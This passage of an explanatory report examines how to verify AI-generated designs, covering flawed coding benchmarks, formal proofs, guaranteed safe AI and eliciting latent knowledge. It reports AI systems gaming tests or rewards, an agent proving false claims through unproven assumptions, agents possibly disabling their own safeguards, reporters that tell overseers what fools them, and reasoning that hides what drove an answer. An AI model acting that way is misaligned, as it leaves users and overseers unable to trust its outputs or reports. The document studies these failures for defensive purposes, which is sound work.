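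QMU is still part of the yearly assessments, and its inputs must be kept up to date. Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as the stockpile's found no deterioration that mattered for performance, according to JASON (2026). Later tests began to find some effects of ageing, and NNSA responded in 2021 with a ten-year research programme.

### Designs outside the data

Matching real measurements is a reason to trust a simulator, but not necessarily for designs unlike the ones measured. The National Research Council concluded that laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design were sufficiently "close" to designs they had already tested. It also asked the laboratories to find ways to measure closeness.

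This is a particular problem for AI-generated designs, because users often want them because they are unfamiliar. Suppose engineers have checked a heat simulator against mounts with ribs between 2 and 5 millimetres thick, and the AI model proposes ribs of half a millimetre. The simulator will still return a temperature, but nobody has measured how wrong it is for ribs that thin. An uncertainty estimated from the thicker ribs may be far too small, so the calculated M/U may be misleadingly high.

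Running a simulation again doesn't show that it is accurate because, as Tan points out, a tool can be repeatable without being valid. In Tan's case study, favourable stress results were not enough for an automatic pass when there was insufficient evidence of the simulation's accuracy.

The engineers would do better to keep the model's search within the range they have measured, although this may rule out the best designs, or to extend that range by building and heating a few thin ribs. Such tests are cheap for a mount, but where engineers rely on simulation because full tests are banned, they may still be unable to test part of the design.

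### Passing the tests without being right

The best evidence of how often outputs pass their tests without being right comes from software, because other people can examine the programs afterwards. Much of this evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and must change the program to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works and whether the rest of the program still works.

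For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were. METR made this adjustment because the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted.

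Some changes were rejected only for poor style, while others broke something else or failed to fix the original problem. The result shows how much a set of tests can miss, but it doesn't measure what current models can do, because the newest model in the comparison was from 2025 and the models had no chance to respond to feedback.

OpenAI gave up on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Many tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working programs. The share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 didn't solve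 consistently.

Models had also seen some of the answers. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled from a program's release notes that a later version had an extra setting, and it reasoned that the hidden tests would check for it, although the problem description didn't require it. You can't tell from a score whether a model passed through skill or through this kind of prior knowledge of the test.

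If the designer model has access to the acceptance tests, it may write a program that gives the right answers only in the tested cases. It may do this deliberately or because it learned that passing tests earns reward. Withholding some tests helps, as long as the user doesn't share their results with the model and then reuse them. The user can also include a test that contradicts the specification, since a program that passes it must have been fitted to the tests.

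OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, but withdrew that advice after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the fault human reviewers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. That fault is worse than overly strict tests for someone deciding whether to act on an output.

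Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, has tried to grade more of what maintainers care about. Its benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*, combines tests with criteria written by the maintainers of real projects. In the harder second version, a change that misses any essential criterion gets zero. Some criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, the model should find and fix both. A test based only on the user's report would pass a model that fixed only the reported bug.

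When Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* appeared in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. The following month, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are averages over many criteria, not the share of changes a maintainer would accept, but they are low enough that many changes could fix the reported problem and still be wrong.

Passing most of the tests isn't good evidence that a design is nearly right. In MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code, models that fail typically pass at least 90% of the tests, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The remaining tests may cover the rare cases that make a program hard to get right.

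A single success can also mislead because a model may answer the same question differently next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

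A model is inevitably less likely to get several answers right in a row than to get one right. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer four questions in a row correctly about 89% of the time. But many products need this consistency. If an AI-generated design itself contains an AI model, like the battery monitor that Daw and Holloway assessed, testers should run each case many times with slight variations. They should take particular care with a model that works from drawings, because most of the errors Kelly and colleagues found were in understanding images.

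### Staged trials in medicine

Medicine has long used staged testing to decide whether to accept drugs that nobody fully understands. Researchers test a candidate drug in the laboratory and in animals, then give it to a small group of people, mainly to look for harm. In later trials they look for a suitable dose and signs of benefit, and in Phase 3 they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Because the early groups are small, most bad candidates fail while few people are at risk.

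AI-generated proteins are entering the first of these stages. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News. Laboratories can tolerate a failure rate of almost 90%, which would be intolerable in a bridge or a lock, because a protein that does nothing in a test tube harms nobody and they can keep the ones that bind.

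A binding test measures whether a protein attaches to its target, and often how strongly. It doesn't show whether this changes the course of a disease. The protein might also bind to something else in the body, provoke an immune reaction, or break down before it reaches the right tissue. Drug developers have to test for each of these separately, and the only sure way to find out how patients respond to the protein is to give it to them.

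Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is much further along. The company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The trial's size will limit which side effects it can rule out. By the rule of three, if 300 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people, so regulators keep watching for rare harms after they approve a drug.

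Engineers can test an AI-generated output in stages when it allows partial or limited use. A workshop could try an AI-generated mount on the bench, then on an uncrewed flight, before ordering a thousand. Staging would not have caught the problem with Wentworth's fusion generator, because a small trial would have shown only that it produced power.

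## Mathematical proof about the output

If a lock has 18 billion billion possible codes, a trillion random tries would almost certainly miss a second code that opens it. A mathematical proof can rule out a second code, because a single argument can cover every possible code without trying any of them. But a proof covers only the claim that somebody wrote down, and it is only as reliable as the program that checks it and the description of the lock it starts from.

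### A proof for the lock

Suppose a designer model writes this program for a lock whose correct code is k:

1. Set a marker d to 0.
2. Compare the entered code x with k, one digit at a time, for all 64 digits. Whenever two digits differ, set d to 1.
3. Send the signal to open if d is still 0. Otherwise do nothing.

The specification requires that for every x, open(x) ⇔ x = k. The model can prove this by showing that, at every step of the comparison, d is 0 exactly when x and k agree on all the digits compared so far.

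- Before the first comparison, d is 0 and there are no digits to disagree about, so the statement is true.
- Suppose it is true after i digits. If the next two digits match, d doesn't change and the statement remains true. If they differ, d becomes 1 and never returns to 0, and x and k no longer agree on every digit so far, so the statement is true in that case too.
- It is therefore true after all 64 digits. At that point d is 0 exactly when x = k, and the program opens the lock exactly when d is 0.

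The faulty lock that ignores its last digit compares only 63 digits. For that program, the same argument shows that d is 0 when the first 63 digits agree, which isn't enough to conclude that x = k. The proof fails at this last step, which points to the fault.

### Proofs from an untrusted supplier

In the 1990s George Necula, then at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how a computer could safely run a program from a stranger. His method, *proof-carrying code*, makes the supplier do the hard work:

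1. The user publishes a rule that every program must obey, such as staying within its own part of the memory.
2. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The user's software reads the program and computes a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the rule.
4. A proof checker goes through the proof one step at a time, and accepts the program only if the steps establish that formula.

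The user doesn't have to trust the supplier or know how it found the proof. If someone alters the program on its way to the user, the formula usually changes and the old proof fails. If the proof still works, the altered program also obeys the rule.

Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this arrangement suits language models because it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense. The checker rejects the invalid proof, and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than human-written code.

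The checker must be reliable, and a proof can help with that too. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker for BPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the core of the Linux operating system. Keel's developers proved their checker correct, then compared it with an unverified one by fuzzing, which meant giving both about 64 million altered proofs. Keel never crashed or hung. The unverified checker had several bugs, including two that only the fuzzing revealed. The fuzzing also tested assumptions that Keel's proof relies on, such as the compiler producing the right machine code, though it couldn't strengthen the proof itself.

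Some answers can be proved correct with a small piece of evidence. A program that claims a number isn't prime can supply two smaller factors, and anyone can multiply them to check. A *certifying algorithm* supplies such evidence with every answer.

Negative answers are harder to support. If a security tool finds a way to attack a network, an engineer can follow the path it reports. If the tool reports that no path exists, she has nothing to look at. Tobias Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example of how to certify such an answer. Suppose a solver claims that no choice of true or false for x and y satisfies all four of these rules:

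1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

The certificate takes two steps. If x were false, rule 1 would make y true, which breaks rule 2, so x must be true. But if x is true, rule 3 makes y true, which breaks rule 4. Each step lists the rules it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. This keeps the checker small enough to be proved correct, even when the solver is a huge program that uses many shortcuts.

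Mathematicians use the same arrangement in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step against basic logical axioms in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a check's result to be reliable. For a proof about the lock's program, it includes the following.

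| Part of the trusted base | What has to be true of it |
|---|---|
| Specification | The formula expresses what the owner wanted |
| Axioms | Nobody has added a false statement that the checker accepts without proof |
| Proof checker | It rejects every invalid proof |
| Formal model | Its account of each instruction matches what the processor does |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the program says |
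| Supporting software | Nothing else on the computer interferes with the program |
| Hardware | The processor and memory aren't faulty |
| Delivery | The lock runs the same program that the proof is about |

Engineers can remove some of these assumptions. For example, a proof about the machine code itself does not depend on the compiler being correct. Other assumptions always remain, and several have failed in practice.

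Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions that in the summer of 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. One defence is to check each proof with several kernels. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

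The supporting software can fail too. In an experiment described on the blog kirancodes, Claude fuzzed a compression library written in Lean for about 19 hours and 105 million runs, and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

Sometimes a sound proof covers something slightly different from what needs checking. Anthropic's FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and the code that runs. The team doesn't promise that all three agree, so someone has to read the Lean statements by hand.

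A supplier can at best list whatever must still be taken on trust. The Ethereum Foundation did this for a Lean verification of a virtual processor. Its list includes Lean's kernel, the step that extracts the claims from the code, and the translation of the official processor specification. It also includes less common assumptions, such as the correctness of certain lookup tables. Anyone who wants to attack or check the proof could start with that list.

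### A verification farm with no trusted agents

Philipp has tried to make the trusted base as small as possible when AI agents write everything. He designed his system for agents that may be mistaken, or may behave like opponents whose reward depends on passing the verifier. Many verification tools let a programmer add assumptions without proving them. An agent can exploit this by assuming something false, which lets it prove any claim. Philipp cites an earlier project in which a model learned to do this.

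In his system, a person decides what to build and reviews each specification, but nobody reviews the code or the proofs. After the review, the system freezes the specification and rejects any changes by the implementing agents. A separate agent then reruns every check from a clean start. Each product comes with a manifest that lists what a user must still trust, including every assumption, and a tool compares the manifest with the code.

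The system accepts a solver's answer only if a verified checker accepts the answer's certificate. It certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 packages of code. In the process, Philipp found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including z3, which many verification tools depend on. Some of these solvers could report that no solution existed when there was one.

He also attacked the system with deliberate defects. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the process let attacks through in six places, which he repaired and tested again. One defect simply swapped a checker's two exit commands. Before he extended the proof to the final step, the altered checker passed verification and then printed "verified" every time it rejected something.

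Philipp acknowledges that freezing a specification doesn't make it correct. The protective tools also run under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

### Proofs that nobody has read

In mathematics, people will trust a checked proof even when it is far too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out. The proof, which he found with Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

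Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, accepted the result on this basis. When asked whether he understood it, he answered "Not yet," according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). He thinks the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, so a proof that passes will very probably convince him too once he has worked through it.

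OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October, is a similar case. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Because OpenAI also published a version in Lean, other researchers can rely on the theorem while still learning how that construction works. Reading everything first would take a long time, since OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts that month, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

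This kind of trust is reasonable partly because famous theorems are easy to state. The Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on a line or two, and Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, already contained it. When Claude produced a complete Lean proof in September, a separate program confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement and not an easier one. People had to agree only on the short statement, because Lean's kernel checked the 13 million lines of proof. A user who asks for a new program usually has no such statement to start from.

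### Stating that a program does nothing else

The formula for the lock did not rule out a display that shows the code, a maintenance port that opens the door, or many other unwanted features. Computer scientists have general ways to forbid such features without listing each one.

*Memory safety* means that a program reads and writes memory only while that memory belongs to it. Without this, someone might type a code too long for its slot, so that the extra digits overwrite k. A proof about the comparison would then apply to the wrong k.

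A user can also list the only actions the program may take, rather than forbidding it to delete files, send messages and so on. The lock's program needs only to read the keypad and send one signal, so the claim to prove is that it never does anything else. Sometimes this depends only on the program's structure, which Rice's theorem doesn't cover. For example, if the code contains no instruction that can reach the network, and can't create one, a checker can confirm that without working out what the rest of the program does.

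*Non-interference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, is about influence. It means that changing one thing makes no difference to another. For the display, the claim is that for every entered code x and any two correct codes k₁ and k₂:

display(k₁, x) = display(k₂, x)

If the display is the same whatever the correct code is, nobody can learn the code from it. The same rule can't apply to the bolt, which has to respond to k for the lock to work. The owner can instead require the bolt to behave identically for k₁ and k₂ only when both differ from x, so that someone who guesses wrong learns only that the guess was wrong.

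Non-interference is even more useful against a hidden function that waits for a signal. Let s be any series of keypad entries, and m₁ and m₂ any two series of messages to the maintenance port. The user can require that:

bolt(s, m₁) = bolt(s, m₂)

A proof of this equation rules out every message that would open the door, including those a tester would not think to try.

The equation covers only what the formal model includes. Suppose the program stopped at the first wrong digit instead of comparing all 64. It would take slightly longer to reject a guess with more correct digits at the start, and someone with an accurate clock could work out the code in about 64 tries. A proof about the display and the bolt would still be valid, because time doesn't appear in either equation.

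### The proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs of this kind were too expensive for most software. Inc. Russia describes an AI tool that verified the Signal messaging app's protocol in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar job once took three specialists five months.

The largest demonstration so far is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The libraries already had fuzz tests, and the team turned 239 of these into claims about every input up to a certain size.

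*Pre-QED* (2026) describes a pipeline that compiles a library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. The pipeline then generates the whole specification automatically by combining that program with formal descriptions of RISC-V and of how Linux runs programs. Claude writes the proof, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checks it.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. An assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code. The claim holds for a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on the modelled processor and operating system.

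RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the whole job took a few weeks and about 180 million lines of proof, and that a typical proof was about 600,000 lines long. When a bug made a proof fail, Claude repaired the code and proved the new version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Years of fuzzing had missed it, which isn't surprising, since fuzzers mostly try small inputs.

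These proofs show only that particular bad things don't happen. A library that turned every photograph into a black square would pass, unless its fuzz test contained an assertion about the picture. Each proof also covers only the way its fuzz test uses the library, so, as *Pre-QED* points out, the proof can hold while the library remains buggy. For example, if the test always opens a file, reads it and closes it, the proof doesn't cover programs that read a file after closing it. The *Pre-QED* team has written broader specifications for 29 libraries, meant to cover every legal use, and published them as challenges that others can try to prove.

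### Verified but vacuous

When an AI writes both the program and its specification, the proof may establish almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can attach an *ensures clause*, a promise about the result, to a piece of code, and the verifier then has to prove it.

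The paper's example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose a separate specification file contains a condition called MaxCorrect, which is meant to define the right answer.

- A program with no ensures clause makes no promise about its result. Dafny still checks some things, for instance that the program finishes, and then accepts it. MaxCorrect sits unused in its file.
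- A program may promise to satisfy MaxCorrect when MaxCorrect itself requires only that the result isn't negative. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program can return 0, and Dafny accepts it.
- A proof tells the user something about the maximum only if MaxCorrect is strong enough. It could say, for example, that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger.

The team then used other researchers' published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for three sets of coding problems. They counted how many programs the verifier accepted (level 1), how many of those had any ensures clause (level 2), and how many had one that mentioned a condition from the specification file (level 3).

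| Set of problems | Level 1: accepted by Dafny | Level 2: has an ensures clause | Level 3: clause refers to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

Levels 2 and 3 are shares of the accepted programs, so only about 30 of the 1,625 HumanEval programs that a report might have called "verified" had a proof tied to a named specification.

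Vempaty and colleagues note that the published method was never meant to prove full correctness. Its example prompt has no ensures clause, and it lists expected results that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Claude copied that pattern. They object to summarising the outcome as a single percentage. A proof that fails level 3 isn't necessarily empty, since a programmer can write a good promise directly into the clause without naming anything. A clause that names a condition which is always true would also pass. All the results come from one model, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from the model's ability.

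About 93% of all the HumanEval attempts produced programs that passed the basic tests. A user could reasonably have trusted many of these programs because of the tests rather than the proofs.

The team also built a stricter pipeline, VCG, in which every part of a program must have an ensures clause that refers to the specification. This closes the gap between levels 1 and 3. But a clause can refer to a weak specification, as in the program that returns 0. On one set of problems in the language Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did.

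These failures could come from weak specifications, but also from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the software that runs the tests, or the tests themselves. The team didn't determine how many failures each caused. They also checked the specifications more directly, by turning each specification's promise into a program and testing whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed this check and three related ones.

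If the hidden tests are accurate, a user who acted on every verified program in the first set would act on 956 good ones and 124 bad ones. That does more good than harm only if the harm from a bad program is less than 7.7 times the benefit of a good one. This limit is very low for a proof, and it comes almost entirely from the parts that the verifier doesn't check.

Proofs can also fail a user when her requirements contradict each other. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, describes a shop with two rules: delivery is free from $50, and the total must never fall when a customer adds an item. With delivery, a basket worth $49.99 costs $54.98, while one worth $50 costs $50, so no program can obey both rules. Three language models detected the conflict, resolved it in different ways and passed their own tests.

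Shashank's system has separate models write formal versions of each requirement without seeing the output. Where two versions disagree, it finds a case that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the user which is right. On four hardware designs, relying on AI-written assertions certified 23% of the violated requirements, while his system certified none. On code, it wrongly certified three violations, all in one task where both formal versions had resolved an ambiguity the same way.

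A good specification also helps the prover. In an Anthropic experiment with 21 known logic bugs, Claude Mythos 5 tried to find each one by writing an informal proof that the code was correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that it found eight when it had to infer the intended rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied it. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that leaving specifications to AI can give developers a false sense of security.

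### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from programs to physical devices, and eventually to AI systems that act in the world. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the device affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
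- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the device meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may instead put an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The payload mount makes a simple example. Suppose the safety specification is that the payload never gets hotter than 60°C. In the world model, the payload's temperature is that of the surrounding structure plus the heat the electronics produce times the mount's resistance to heat flow:

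T = T₀ + Q × R

Engineers rarely know such numbers exactly, so the model gives ranges. The structure is at most 25°C, the electronics produce at most 20 watts, and the resistance is at most 1.5 degrees per watt. T rises with each of these, so it cannot exceed 25 + 20 × 1.5 = 55°C. This calculation covers every combination of values within the ranges, which no number of tests could do.

If a rib cracks and doubles the resistance, the payload may reach 85°C. The proof is still valid, but the mount no longer matches the world model.

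Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Their main reason is that no amount of intelligence lets an AI do what is mathematically impossible, so a proof should constrain even a system much cleverer than the people who rely on it. A test may show only that the system hasn't yet found a way around its constraints. They expected AI to do the hard work of finding proofs, so people would need to trust only a simple program that checks them. They also proposed chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules.

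The results for 123 libraries and the Riemann hypothesis have largely confirmed the expectation about proofs, at least for software and mathematics. That expectation looked speculative in 2023.

The best-funded attempt at the rest is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would use world models and proofs to approve or block other AI systems' actions in areas such as running power grids. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a new organisation for the machine-learning part because general-purpose models were improving quickly. It shifted its effort to tools that help people write models and specifications and check proofs about them. That seems sensible, because finding proofs has turned out to be the easier problem.

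### Whether the world model is good enough

Andrew Dickson, a software engineer, thinks the approach can deliver far less than its proponents claim. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that proofs are about symbols, and that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model behind it. For the threats people worry about most, such as an engineered virus, a useful model would have to cover human bodies in enormous detail. Nobody has such a model, or the measurements to feed into it. He expects at best guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, and doubts that cleverer AI will change this soon, because the main obstacle is a lack of data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher who also maintains a widely used software-testing tool, has similarly objected that no adequate world model exists for most uses.

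Dickson adds that guarantees about physical things are hard to transfer. Anyone can copy a program with its proof and check both again. But a proof about a mount doesn't show whether the workshop built a particular mount to the drawing, or whether it has cracked since, so someone has to inspect each one repeatedly.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can use wide ranges for uncertain values, as in the mount example, so that the proof holds for any value in the range. They add that engineers can choose designs that are easy to model, such as the mechanical stop for the lock's bolt, and that a device can check whether the proof's assumptions hold while it runs. If a sensor shows that the structure is above 25°C, the device can switch to a simpler mode that engineers have proved safe on weaker assumptions.

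These replies are convincing for some devices, but wide ranges can rule out good designs. If the resistance might be anywhere up to 3 degrees per watt, the proof fails and the engineers have to reject a mount that may be good. The engineers also have to know which quantities to include. A range for the resistance doesn't help if the payload is heated by a nearby cable that nobody put in the model. Monitors are physical devices too, and can fail in ways the model leaves out.

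Processors are a special case, so the software results of 2026 don't settle the dispute. Engineers design a RISC-V chip to follow a written list of instructions, so a formal model of it can be nearly exact. But a proof still doesn't protect against failing hardware or user mistakes, as Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, notes in Inc. Russia. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further flaws in the verified code.

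Most of what a dangerous design can affect doesn't follow a written list of rules. Physicists might manage to model the plasma and reactor walls of Wentworth's fusion generator, as a proof that it can't melt down would require, but proving that nobody can turn it into a bomb would require a model of everything people could do with the parts.

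## Asking the model about its own output

A designer model may have detected something about its output that the user can't see, such as the danger in Wentworth's fusion generator. Asking the model takes a minute and is usually the easiest check available. But if the model reports no flaw, the user may be unable to verify that.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem using an imaginary vault. *Latent* knowledge here means facts that a model uses in its computation but that people can't observe for themselves.

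An AI protects a diamond with machinery that is too complicated for the owner to operate:

1. A *predictor* takes the camera's footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The system searches through many series of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

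The owner can't follow most of these plans, so she judges them by the video. A plan that stops a thief scores well, but so does one that lets the thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want the owner to depend on installing sensors faster than the AI finds ways to fool them.

The predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore proposes adding a *reporter*, a part that draws on the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With an honest reporter, the owner could reject a bad plan without understanding how it fools the camera. An engineer could similarly ask whether a payload mount will stay cool or only appear to in the simulation.

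### Two reporters with the same score

People would train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer.

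| What happens | Is the diamond there? Direct translator | Is the diamond there? Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and looks safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers undetectably | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last case, and people can't label that case correctly because it fools them too. Suppose people label 10,000 videos, and a reporter loses a point each time its answer differs from the label. A perfect human simulator loses nothing, because the labels are what people concluded. The translator loses a point each time people were fooled. If they were never fooled, the two reporters tie, and if they were fooled 20 times, the simulator finishes 20 points ahead. More data of this kind can never put the translator ahead.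 In practice, a model would imitate people imperfectly, which might give the translator some advantage.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator and describe a counterexample to each. One approach is to compare answers across many inputs. Suppose a thief uses the same trick in two nearly identical situations but leaves a visible clue in only one. The human simulator reports tampering only where the clue is visible. People comparing the answers might notice this pattern, and training could penalise it.

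The counterexample is a reporter that predicts what people will believe and keeps its answers consistent under every check they can apply, for instance by inventing an innocent difference between the two situations. The computation this takes depends mostly on how people think, not on how complicated the predictor is. With a complicated enough predictor, passing the checks could therefore take less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still make honest translation easier.

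In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that in some cases feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest model, if training doesn't favour any model over others that perform equally well. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's feedback to label programs as correct or incorrect. All her labels in training are right, but some programs outside the training data have bugs too subtle for her to find. The model may learn to predict which programs are correct, or which ones she would call correct, and either way it scores perfectly in training. If she does make mistakes in training, and a model can learn to predict them, every model with the best possible score imitates her.

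The theorem shows that training can produce a dishonest model, but not how often it will. Language models learn from a great deal of honest writing before anyone trains them to answer questions about their own work, which might make honest answers more likely. But the same writing also teaches them to predict what people will believe, so it might instead favour answers that are convincing but false.

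In 2021 ARC was optimistic about making significant progress within a year. Its current plan is broader. *Returning to ARC*, which announced Christiano's return as executive director in 2026, describes an attempt to explain how a network's computation produces its behaviour in training, and then to predict its behaviour elsewhere. Such an explanation might show, for example, that a model answers truthfully only when its inputs appear to come from training. The announcement estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

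*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that scheming may be irrelevant to how well a model performs, so an explanation of the performance could leave the scheming out. Someone at ARC replied that ARC's answers to most such questions are much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a method closer to simply asking the model. It would train a model under several labelled levels of oversight, then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model generalizing correctly from those levels to one that nobody can provide.

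### Whether written reasoning mentions what mattered

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. A user can read it for signs of a flaw without asking the model anything. Reading it is useful only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it mentions what led the model to its answer.

Researchers usually test faithfulness with hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

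A 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues is the usual baseline. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

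These higher figures are not evidence that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier test and 74.8% in the newer one, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same cases differently gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from an illicitly obtained answer key, 53.9% of those presented as an expert's opinion, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. So if an engineer says she likes thin ribs, a model may favour them without mentioning her preference.

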